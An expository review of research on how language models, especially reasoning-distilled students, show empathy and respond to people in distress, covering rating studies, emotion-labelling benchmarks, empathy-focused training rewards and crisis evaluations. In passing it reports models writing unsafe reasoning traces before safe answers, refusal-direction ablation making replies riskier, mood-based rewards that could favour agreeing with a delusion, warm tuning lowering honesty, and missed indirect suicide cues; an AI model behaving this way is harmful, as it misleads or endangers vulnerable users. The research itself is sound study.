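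Psychologists often distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing or responding to those feelings. For a language model, both terms describe only what its text displays. Reasoning could help with cognitive empathy, because working out why someone is upset involves weighing clues, but it is less obvious why reasoning would make a reply warmer.

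### Expert ratings of two students

The best evidence from human raters comes from *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, by Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026). Nine models each answered 500 messages from people seeking counselling. The messages came from three public collections, and AI had reworded some of them. The models were instructed to answer as a licensed psychiatrist in at most 512 tokens. Two raters with psychiatric training, both co-authors, scored all 4,500 replies without knowing which model had written them.

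The raters scored six attributes from 1 to 5. The team groups guidance, informativeness and safety as cognitive support, and empathy, helpfulness and interpretation (roughly, how well the reply reflects what the user is going through) as affective resonance. Across the nine models, safety averaged 4.89, interpretation 4.85, informativeness 4.11, helpfulness 4.06, empathy 4.03 and guidance 3.80.

In Badawi and colleagues' grouping, the models averaged 4.27 on the three cognitive attributes and 4.31 on the three affective ones. These averages don't show the persistent gap the researchers see between good information and weaker emotional quality. The models were good at avoiding harm and reflecting the user's situation, and weaker at both practical guidance and empathy.

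The nine models include two DeepSeek students and Instruct models of the same family and size. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used the same nine models with 1,000 conversations and three raters. Its conversations came from the same three collections, so the two studies' ratings may overlap. Each cell in the table gives the Instruct model's score, then the student's.

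| Pair and number of conversations | Empathy | Helpfulness | Guidance | Informativeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 500 | 4.12 / 4.24 | 4.43 / 3.83 | 3.98 / 3.67 | 4.44 / 3.78 | 4.96 / 4.96 |
| Llama 8B, 1,000 | 4.36 / 4.16 | 4.42 / 3.87 | 4.07 / 3.72 | 4.51 / 3.92 | 4.89 / 4.76 |
| Qwen 7B, 500 | 3.86 / 4.31 | 4.15 / 3.79 | 3.83 / 3.53 | 3.96 / 3.76 | 4.59 / 4.94 |
| Qwen 7B, 1,000 | 4.01 / 4.25 | 4.13 / 3.80 | 3.89 / 3.60 | 4.08 / 3.88 | 4.55 / 4.72 |

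The students scored lower than the Instruct models on helpfulness, guidance and informativeness in every comparison. On empathy, the Qwen student scored higher than the Instruct model in both studies, and the Llama student did so in only one. In the 500-conversation study, the two students ranked second and third of nine models on empathy, behind GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with the team's description of open models as emotionally flat.

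In that study, the Llama student had a higher average empathy rating than the Instruct model but also a larger share of low ratings, with 23.8% at 3 or lower compared with the Instruct model's 16.2%. The raters also picked a favourite reply in 260 conversations. They chose GPT-4o 123 times, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 84 times, and GPT-4o-mini and the two students 22 times in total.

In one sample conversation, the user had felt since middle school that nothing around them was real, and now had disturbing thoughts about harming others. The Llama student's reply was warm but less useful. It offered sympathy and urged the user to see a professional, but it linked the feelings to schizophrenia and dissociative identity disorder and never mentioned derealisation, the usual name for the experience. The raters gave it 4 for empathy and 3 for guidance and safety. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named derealisation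 but got the same six scores, so the ratings don't capture some differences that could matter to a frightened person.

Neither student was trained from the Instruct model it is compared with, but the ratings do show that a student with no documented safety training can write replies that experts find about as empathic as those of an ordinary chat model.

Failed replies may also distort the Qwen comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced no coherent reply to the sample message, and the raters gave it 0 for every attribute, although the scale starts at 1. Its scores vary unusually widely on all six attributes, which suggests more such failures. If 7% of its replies scored 0, the rest would average about 4.94 for safety, in line with the other models, and 4.15 for empathy. Excluding those zeros would shrink the student's lead on empathy from 0.45 to about 0.16 and roughly double its deficit on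 guidance.

If the students' traces counted towards the 512-token limit, they left less room for advice, which could explain part of the students' lower scores for guidance and informativeness. The pattern may also reflect a real effect of reasoning. *RLVER* (2025), which trained models with rewards based on emotion, found that thinking models mainly gained insight and empathic depth, while non-thinking models became better at proposing practical solutions.

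### An automated test of the 32B student

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled 32B model with a chat-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to choose a model for an Italian-language chatbot that combines a user's words with readings from facial-expression software. They tested the models on five invented conversations, 21 rounds in all, with made-up facial readings. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored the replies.

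The judge scored empathy by checking whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings, used kind and non-judgemental language, and asked gentle open questions. The student scored 0.938 out of 1 and the Qwen chat model 0.886. The student also followed the chatbot's general instructions better (0.662 against 0.543), although both models scored below the team's pass mark of 0.8 on this measure.

Both models had perfect scores on the crisis test, but so did the other two, one of which has only 3 billion parameters. The instructions contained a fixed safety message. To pass, a model had to reproduce it word for word when a user showed signs of self-harm or acute distress, and leave it out otherwise. A model could pass without being able to write a good reply of its own to a suicidal person.

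An AI judge's scores are also weak evidence for a difference of 0.05. In their 1,000-conversation study, Badawi and colleagues found that four AI judges scored empathy between 0.58 and 0.82 points higher than the human experts did on the five-point scale. Inflation that was the same for two models would not affect a comparison between them, but ranking errors would. On a measure of agreement on ranking, where 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.84 and 0.91 for empathy. But because there were only nine models to rank, the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.33 and 0.48.

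### Thinking mode and the urge to give advice

A model trained to solve problems might respond to sadness with a list of solutions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the company Cylingo studied this tendency in 49 models in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* Each model held three-turn conversations with a simulated user about subjects such as grief, loneliness and trauma. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including advice restraint, which means withholding advice when appropriate.

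Advice restraint was the weakest dimension among leading models. It fell by 2.44 points from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the average across all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, so the model could hold back but did not do so by default.

The team had earlier concluded from comparisons between different models that reasoning made them worse at this kind of support. It withdrew that conclusion after testing each of 11 models with thinking on and off. None became significantly worse with thinking on, and the pooled change was +0.17 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57). A large average loss from thinking is therefore unlikely, at least as scored by an AI judge.

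This test isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. It can't measure how reasoning training changes the weights, because both settings use the same trained model. In the refusal experiments, s1.1-32B remained much less cautious than its starting model even when it answered without a trace, and a change in tone could also persist without one.

The two research teams also disagree about what a good reply contains. Badawi's raters rewarded structured next steps, while Huang's judge took points off for advice that came too soon. A student model that offers sympathy and few suggestions would look weak on the first measure and strong on the second. Which standard is right depends on the person, since someone grieving may want to be heard, while someone planning to harm themselves needs clear direction towards help.

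### Naming an emotion

A poor reply may also come from misreading the user. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested how well models label the feelings in short texts. The models sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, graded Amazon reviews on a five-level scale, and chose one of 27 emotions for social-media comments from the GoEmotions dataset.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision P is the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds:

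$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 50 comments express sadness, and a model labels 40 comments as sad, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. For tasks with more than two labels, Huang and Wang averaged the scores for all labels, weighted by how common each label is. A model can therefore miss a rare emotion almost every time with little effect on its average score.

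Huang and Wang compared distilled models with undistilled ones, and thinking mode on with thinking mode off. The next table shows the first comparison for the study's four student models, as F1 percentages with the undistilled model first. The last column gives each model's best result when the prompt could include up to 50 worked examples.

| Pair | Film reviews, no examples | Amazon, no examples | 27 emotions, no examples | 27 emotions, best result |
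|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97.6 → 92.2 | 67.2 → 58.3 | 27.9 → 21.0 | 33.4 → 32.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 97.3 → 95.8 | 74.7 → 61.9 | 38.0 → 34.0 | 39.6 → 38.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 97.8 → 96.0 | 63.8 → 69.0 | 34.0 → 34.7 | 37.9 → 41.1 |
| Llama 70B | 98.0 → 97.1 | 82.5 → 64.1 | 38.6 → 34.0 | 39.8 → 44.6 |

Without examples, the students did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. Only the Llama 70B row is likely to be a true before-and-after comparison. Without examples, the 70B student scored 18.4 points below its starting model on Amazon reviews and 4.6 below it on emotions, but with examples it scored 4.8 points above it on emotions.

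The examples may have shown the student how to apply the labels, or only how to answer in the required JSON format. The student's losses on IFEval suggest that format could be part of the problem. Either way, distillation doesn't seem to have destroyed its ability to tell emotions apart.

The largest loss that Huang and Wang report, 19.9 points on film reviews, comes from comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, not from testing a student. Both models reached 99.3 when given examples, so R1 can evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones.

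*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concluded that a student's starting model matters more than its size, because the Qwen 32B student beat the Llama 70B student by 6.69 points. But in Huang and Wang's results, the undistilled Llama 70B was better than the undistilled Qwen 32B on Amazon reviews. Llama lost more in distillation, so its starting skill on that task can't explain why its student fell behind.

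The second comparison tested seven other models, from Alibaba, IBM and Mistral, with thinking on and off. Thinking improved the results for 27 emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. Each model was counted twice, once without examples and once at its best, so six models improved and one, the smallest, got worse. The average gain was 4.3 points without examples and 3.4 points with each model at its best. Thinking lowered the score in 8 of 14 comparisons on Amazon reviews and in 5 of 14 on film reviews, mostly by less than a point.

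Huang and Wang read some of the traces to find out why. When a review was clearly positive, a model sometimes focused on a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, until it changed its verdict. The same attention to detail helped when the model had to distinguish disappointment from sadness, where small clues matter.

Three of the four students were worse at naming emotions when given no examples, and the gains from thinking don't show that distillation improves emotion recognition. No model did very well. The best F1 score for the 27 emotions was 47.0, from Qwen3-14B with thinking on.

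### Recognising distress and answering it

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a mental-health benchmark, tests emotion recognition separately from emotional comfort, because a model can easily label a feeling correctly and still respond badly to it. For example, if a user writes that their family would be better off without them, a model might correctly identify sadness and guilt, then reply with tips for improving family relationships.

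Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how much recognition helps in the most serious cases. They gave eight chat models, none of them a DeepSeek student, about 3,200 social-media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In one condition, the models saw only the post. In others, they also received labels identifying its content, a response protocol developed with clinicians, or both. An AI judge checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or agreeing with a harmful belief.

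When models were given only the post, 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. Phi-4-mini, the model that refused most often, declined or failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts across the three collections. Labels describing the kind of message made models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. The clinicians' protocol, which added instructions on how to answer, reduced both refusals and faults.

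The same study connects distress with the internal refusal mechanisms that researchers have found for harmful requests. Goel and colleagues used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, to find a refusal direction in the models' activations. This direction also helped predict which suicidal posts a model would turn away. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, they then removed it from every activation h:

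$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, so the formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. The models refused to answer fewer suicidal posts, but their replies did not reliably improve and in several cases became riskier.

If reasoning distillation weakens refusals through a similar direction, a student might also turn away fewer suicidal users, but nobody has tested this by comparing a student with its starting model. Goel's results give no reason to expect that the student would answer those users well.

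The subject of the training traces may matter more than the presence of reasoning. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) trained a model on traces R1 generated about emotional-support conversations, and its replies were closer to the reference replies than those of a model trained without reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek trained its distilled models mostly on mathematics and code.

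### When users can see the trace

Many chatbots display some of their reasoning, which can affect how a user feels before the answer appears. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Watching AI Think* with 234 people in the United States. Each participant told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a recent situation that brought up difficult feelings, such as stress at work or an argument.

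The researchers divided the participants into three groups. Two groups saw a short statement of the chatbot's aims for five seconds before the advice. One group read that the chatbot aimed to offer empathy without judgement, and the other read that it aimed to offer reliable knowledge and expert guidance. The third group saw no statement. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same prompt for all three groups. Participants then rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100.

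| Visible thinking | Perceived empathy | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally supportive | 55.61 | 49.10 | 65.36 |
| Expertise | 52.15 | 39.17 | 71.62 |
| None | 45.81 | 35.21 | 61.72 |

Perceived empathy, the overall score that combines the other two, was significantly higher with emotionally supportive thinking than with none (p = 0.027). The expertise statements raised understanding and trust, but some participants called the chatbot that showed them "cold" or "uncaring", especially when they had written about their feelings. A few participants found the emotional statements patronising or fake, and others felt let down when plain advice followed a promise of empathy.

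The wait may explain part of the effect. The group without visible thinking did not see the five-second panel, and some participants in the other groups took the pause as a sign of effort. Each exchange had only one message and one reply, so the experiment can't show how people react to visible thinking over a long conversation or in a crisis.

We can only infer how these results apply to a product that displays the trace of a student trained on mathematics. The statements in the experiment were one or two sentences about values, written to make an impression. A student's trace can run to thousands of tokens and is often written as if the message were a problem to solve, with repeated checks and references to "the user". Someone in distress would probably find it closer to the expertise statements than to the supportive ones. Some users may still find it reassuring, as some participants did,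 because it looks careful.

The content of the trace is a more serious concern. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 and the models distilled from it sometimes wrote an unsafe trace before a safe answer. If this happened with a question about suicide methods, a product that displays the trace could show the user dangerous information that was left out of the answer.

A developer could hide the trace and show a short supportive statement instead. In Cox's experiment, such statements raised ratings even though the advice came from the same prompt. A student model could therefore seem more attentive to a suicidal user without being any better at noticing the risk.

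## Training models to reason about a person's feelings

Small models can learn to write reasoning traces about both mathematics and feelings. Several teams trained them to reason about feelings, and the replies improved on most measures. This suggests that the content of a trace matters more for empathy than the habit of reasoning. However, language models did much of the judging, and only one of the teams reports a separate test with people disclosing a crisis. Almost all of this evidence concerns empathy and distress, not refusals.

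### Building a supportive trace

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, divide a supportive trace into four steps. The order reflects an idea from cognitive behavioural therapy, that people's feelings about an event depend on how they interpret it. Suppose a user writes: "I failed my driving test again, for the third time. My little brother passed first go, and nobody at dinner would even mention mine. I'm obviously the useless one." The trace might look like this:

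| Step | What the model works out | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The situation and the emotional cues | A third failed test, a brother's success, silence at dinner |
| Cognition | How the user interprets the situation | The silence means contempt, and the result proves uselessness |
| Emotion | What those beliefs make the user feel | Shame and hurt |
| Support plan | What kind of support to offer | Reassurance that also questions the belief |

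The reply could then be: "Three attempts is a lot of disappointment, and that silence must have stung. But a driving test only measures how you drove that day, and failing it doesn't mean you're useless." A model that tends to solve problems might have offered tips on parallel parking instead.

None of the four steps involves checking for risk. If the user had added that they saw no point in going on, a model could complete every step and still offer only reassurance.

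Zhu's team took its training data from ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations written by crowdworkers. Each supporter message is labelled with its strategy, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. DeepSeek-R1 generated a trace for each message, and the team kept the trace only if its plan matched the label. This left 8,186 of 12,759 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team then trained the model on the other 4,573 with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format, contained all four steps in order and used the same strategy as the human supporter, and 0 otherwise.

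This reward does not depend on the wording of the reply. It also penalises sensible alternatives. For example, if the human supporter had asked the driving-test user a question, a plan to reassure the user would receive no reward.

After both stages, the model chose the same strategy as the human in 30.3% of cases, compared with 26.4% for a model trained on the same conversations without traces. Leaving out any single step lowered this rate by less than one percentage point, but leaving out all four lowered it to 26.3%. Including a trace about the person seems to matter more than the exact steps in the trace.

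The same group compared teachers in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*. A student trained without traces matched the human supporter's exact strategies 23.6% of the time. Training on traces from a single teacher raised this to between 26.7% (GPT-5) and 28.5% (R1). R1 is known for mathematics, but it can evidently write useful traces about feelings when a prompt asks for them. Combining traces from four teachers raised the match rate to 29.7%, but it also gave the student about four times as many examples.

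### Distilling empathic replies

A student model can also learn from a teacher's supportive replies without seeing any reasoning. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to improve replies along three dimensions: cognitive empathy, affective empathy, and compassionate empathy, which adds a wish to help.

The reply "Bad luck, you'll pass next time" to the driving-test message could be rewritten along three dimensions. A cognitive rewrite might acknowledge the painful comparison with the brother, an affective one might focus on how humiliating the dinner felt, and a compassionate one might offer to talk through what went wrong. The researchers tried rewriting along one dimension, all three at once, all three in sequence, and whichever one the first reply most lacked.

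They trained two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, in two stages. The students first learned to imitate good replies. They were then trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows how often a judge preferred the Llama student's reply to one from the same model before this training. In these runs, GPT-4o wrote both the first reply and the improved one.

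| Instruction to the teacher | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reply more empathic | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| Improve all three dimensions at once | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Improve the dimensions in sequence | 70.8% | 96.4% |

GPT-4o and Gemini both judged the student to have improved. The detailed instruction added 19 points under GPT-4o's verdicts but about two under Gemini's, because the student already won nearly every comparison there without it.

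Gemini also rated the best students' replies above GPT-4o's. This may be because GPT-4o answered from a simple prompt, while the students had learned from its improved replies. The students could also have picked up a style that appeals to model judges, and no people rated the replies. Judging by their names, both students probably began as raw pretrained models, so some of the improvement may come simply from learning to answer like an assistant.

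The training situations were mostly far from a crisis. In one example, a takeaway bag splits and someone's tacos land on the ground. Xie and colleagues did not test how the student models handle suicidal messages.

### Three ways to reward the reasoning

Two other teams combined supportive traces with reinforcement learning. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2025) used long Chinese messages from counselling platforms and forums. The model's reasoning covers the user's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the user wants from a reply, and how to respond. In *PEER* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025), the model analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, then chooses a strategy.

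Both teams, like CARE's, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same message, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An output's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four outputs earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first output more likely and the last one less likely. The model therefore learns whatever the reward measures, and the three projects measured different things.

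| | CARE | Empathy-R1 | PEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Source of the traces | R1, filtered by strategy | R1, 200 traces reviewed by a psychology professional | GPT-4o, labelled by crowdworkers |
| Basis of the reward | Format, step order, strategy | Format, match between answer and question | Format, correctness of each step, quality of the reply |
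| Human judges | Three with PhD-level expertise in psychology | Twenty members of the public | Three trained annotators |
| Separate crisis test | None | None | 190 test messages |

Empathy-R1's reward checks that all four parts of the trace are present, but not whether they are right. A second model, trained to tell counsellors' answers from poor ones, awards another point if the answer fits the question closely enough. PEER is the only one of the three to score both the reply and the content of the reasoning. It gives half a point for each correct step, half a point for a reply at least as good as the reference, and one point for a complete format.

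However, the model that awards PEER's points misses many errors. On test data, it caught 67% of faulty conversation analyses, 43% of faulty strategy choices and only 30% of faulty readings of emotion. A model in training could often misread someone's feelings and still earn the points.

In two of the projects, training a model to imitate supportive traces lowered its scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting point. In PEER, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average mood that simulated users reported after a conversation from 72.5 to 26.0 out of 100, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.1. In Empathy-R1, imitation alone slightly lowered the average score on automatic comparisons with human answers, from 0.246 to 0.232, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 0.262. Yao and colleagues think that imitation made the replies rigid. Ordinary distillation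 has only this imitation stage, so replacing mathematical traces with supportive ones might not be enough to improve a model's replies.

Human judges preferred CARE's replies to those of the model trained without traces in 84.3% of comparisons. The published example is less convincing. In it, a person who has lost their job says they feel "no longer needed", like an outcast. Zhu and colleagues criticise the original human reply for playing down the concern, but call CARE's reply effective even though it is nearly the same. CARE's reply also doesn't ask how the person is coping, although feeling unneeded could be an indirect sign of risk.

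For Empathy-R1, members of the public ranked six models' answers to 100 messages. The table gives the percentage of rankings in which each of four of those models came first. Empathy-QA is the team's own collection of messages and PsyQA is an older one.

| Model | First on Empathy-QA | First on PsyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy-R1 | 44.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 11.4 | 9.5 |
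| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6 | 28.0 |

(Yao's team writes that Empathy-R1's result is nearly four times that of its closest competitor. On Empathy-QA it is 2.7 times.)

Qwen's general-purpose thinking mode made little difference. With thinking on, its average rank was slightly worse on Empathy-QA and slightly better on PsyQA. Training aimed at support, by contrast, had a large effect.

That effect may come more from the reward than from the trace. When the researchers removed the four-part trace and kept the rest of the training, BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with human answers, fell only from 0.314 to 0.296. They did not ask people to rank that version. None of the three teams trained one copy of a model on mathematical traces and another on supportive ones, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of what the traces contain.

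### Using a simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent did without example traces. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for improving the mood of a simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, V3 works out how the character would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The reward for the conversation is the final score e_T divided by 100:

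$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

The driving-test user, for example, might secretly want someone to say that the family's silence was unkind. Parking tips could lower the score from 50 to 35, whereas noticing the silence could raise it to 60. If the score was 80 when the conversation ended, the model would receive a reward of 0.8.

The team wrote 500 scenarios, with conversations of up to ten turns. One version of the model had to write a reasoning trace before each reply and received no reward if it left the trace out. The other version replied directly. The team trained both versions with GRPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that limits how far each update can change the model.

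| Training | Trace | Emotional support, mean score | Successful / failed conversations | Everyday chat, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 2% / 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 24% / 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 42% / 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 26% / 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 34% / 10% | 53.0 |

Writing a reasoning trace raised the emotional support score by 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. The best version came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. The best version's scores fell only slightly on other tests, from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

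Another model judge scored five abilities. After PPO, the thinking model was strongest in empathic depth (3.56) and core insight (3.44), the ability to work out what the user needs. The non-thinking model did best at proposing practical solutions (3.77). GRPO produced more balanced models, so this difference between thinking and non-thinking models does not hold in general.

The two prompts also differed in more than whether they asked for a reasoning trace. The thinking prompt told the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies, while the other asked for brief, casual replies with everyday words and interjections. Some of the extra insight could come from the instruction to consider those strategies.

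Models' tendency to offer solutions doesn't seem to depend on reasoning training. Tencent's team placed the models on a scale from −5 for solutions to +5 for empathy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, started below −3, and the thinking version trained with PPO reached +4.08. The model moved away from advice as it learned to write reasoning traces, because the reward favoured empathy.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

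Tencent's team calls its emotion scores verifiable because each change in score follows from written reasoning steps. But nothing outside the simulation can confirm a score the way a correct answer confirms a solution in mathematics. The team cites evidence that the scores correlate with a questionnaire on counselling relationships and with ratings of empathy. This evidence supports using the scores for ordinary supportive conversation, but it doesn't show that the simulated user reacts as a suicidal person would. V3 also simulated the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that V3 scores highly.

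The simulated user's temperament during training had a large effect on scores. When the researchers trained with a more reserved user who accepted fewer of the model's approaches, the thinking model scored 66.4 on the original test instead of 79.2, and the non-thinking model scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Even when tested with reserved users, these models did worse than those trained with the easier user. This is a concern for sensitive conversations because people in distress may hide how they feel.

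In the CARE group's study of multiple strategies, a model judge and human annotators disagreed about which of two fine-tuned Llama models was better. GPT-5 played a distressed person and also judged whether each conversation had relieved the distress. It gave untuned GPT-5, R1 and a large Qwen model success rates of 0%. Among the fine-tuned Llama models, it rated the version that writes its strategies one by one above the version that writes them all together (40.0% against 34.6%). Three human annotators read conversations with the same simulated person and preferred the version that writes its strategies all together, giving it an average rank of 1.66 against 2.00 for the other (1 is best). The annotators and GPT-5 both rated these two versions above a model limited to one strategy at a time.

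PEER shows that a good score with simulated users may reveal little about how a model responds to a crisis. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 190 messages: 104 disclosures of a crisis, 56 harmful requests and 30 requests for a diagnosis or medication advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked whether replies to the disclosures directed the person to a professional, a hotline or someone they trust.

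| Model | Mood of simulated users | Replies to crisis disclosures that point to other help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 72.5 | 9.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.0 | 40.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.1 | 30.8% |

The model that left simulated users in the worst mood was the most likely to direct people in crisis to help. The gap between the two trained models could be due to chance, since it amounts to about ten replies, but the improvement over the untuned model is clear. Even so, the final model suggested no outside help in more than two thirds of its replies to a crisis. (The mood scores come from the untuned model with a simple prompt. In the crisis test, every model received the structured prompt, which asks for short, informal replies and may discourage referrals.)

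None of the three models gave harmful material in any of the 570 replies, even when the request was harmful, so a test limited to refusals would have revealed no problems. The main results in *RLVER* cover emotional support, everyday chat, mathematics, programming and following instructions, but include no separate measure of crisis safety.

Rewarding a model for improving the user's mood is also risky in some sensitive conversations. A user who believes that neighbours are poisoning them may feel better when a chatbot agrees, and a lonely user may feel better when it promises always to be there. A reward based only on how the user feels at the end could encourage both replies, although neither would meet OpenAI's standard.

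### The dispute over warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues argued in 2025 that training models to be warmer makes them less accurate, less truthful and more sycophantic (more likely to agree with a user who is wrong). They rewrote 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, in a warm tone and fine-tuned models on them. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, disinformation and medical questions.

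In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the fine-tuning itself may cause the declines. ShareGPT consists of multi-turn conversations, while most of the tests use single factual questions. To separate the effect of tone from that of this change in material, they trained models on two versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, a warm one and a neutral one that kept ChatGPT's original replies.

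The table gives results for the original model, the neutral version and the warm version, in that order. Honesty is the percentage score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model judge rated the empathy of answers to counselling questions.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Honesty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 / 25 / 41 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 50 / 34 / 42 | 3.47 / 3.25 / 4.28 |
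| Qwen3-8B | 83 / 84 / 80 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 3.95 / 3.04 / 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 / 55 / 59 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 42 / 57 | 3.55 / 3.19 / 4.49 |

Neutral training often reduced accuracy as much as warm training did, or more. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on chat can reduce accuracy without any added warmth. On general knowledge, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored four points lower than the neutral versions, but the warm version of the DeepSeek model scored nine points higher. The DeepSeek model's large loss in mathematics may have the same cause as the losses in DeepSeek students trained on GPT-3.5's short answers, which may have taught them to stop reasoning.

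The experiment did not include a deliberately cold version. If cold rewrites of the same conversations did not reduce accuracy, the conversations alone could not explain the losses, and tone would again be a likely cause.

The second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favourable to the claim in their title. They built 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout, while the other matched its tone to the task and was direct for mathematics, firm where a user might be wrong, and warm for emotional support.

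Most of the damage from the first experiment disappeared, but the warm set still lowered honesty in all three models, from 50 to 27 in Llama, from 31 to 22 in Qwen and from 68 to 55 in the DeepSeek model. With tone matched to the task, the scores were 42 for Llama, 51 for Qwen and 62 for DeepSeek. The test has only 125 items, so the seven-point difference between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance, but the differences for Llama and Qwen are much larger. This experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from warmth, but it suggests that using a warm tone for every task lowers honesty more than using one selectively.

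The reply also barely tests whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. Before any fine-tuning, the three models resisted agreeing with the user in only 3.7 to 6.4% of the test questions, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. Sycophancy is the part of the dispute that matters most for a frightened user with a delusion, because a warm response is safe only if the model can still disagree.

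## How deployed chatbots respond to people in crisis

People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis usually use a finished product that its developer has tuned and often fitted with filters. Evaluations that directly test how these products handle distress suggest that recent chatbots rarely encourage suicide outright but still miss indirect signs of risk. Neither a model's size nor its thinking mode predicts how well it responds.

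### Five models and two thousand messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026, JMIR Mental Health) tested five models on 2,044 messages from 12 public collections of mental-health text. It covers six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm without a wish to die, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The definitions include indirect statements; the preprint (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) gives "Sometimes I wonder if everyone would be better off without me" as an example of suicidal ideation.

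Each model answered every message three times, with no earlier conversation and no added instructions. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written for each category by a team that included psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental illness.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
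|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.936 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 4.915 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok-4-fast, reasoning off | 4.748 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4.722 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 4.548 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because most of the messages showed no crisis. Every model did worse on messages about self-harm. 6.40% of Grok's replies to suicidal messages were harmful, compared with 0.35% of gpt-5-nano's.

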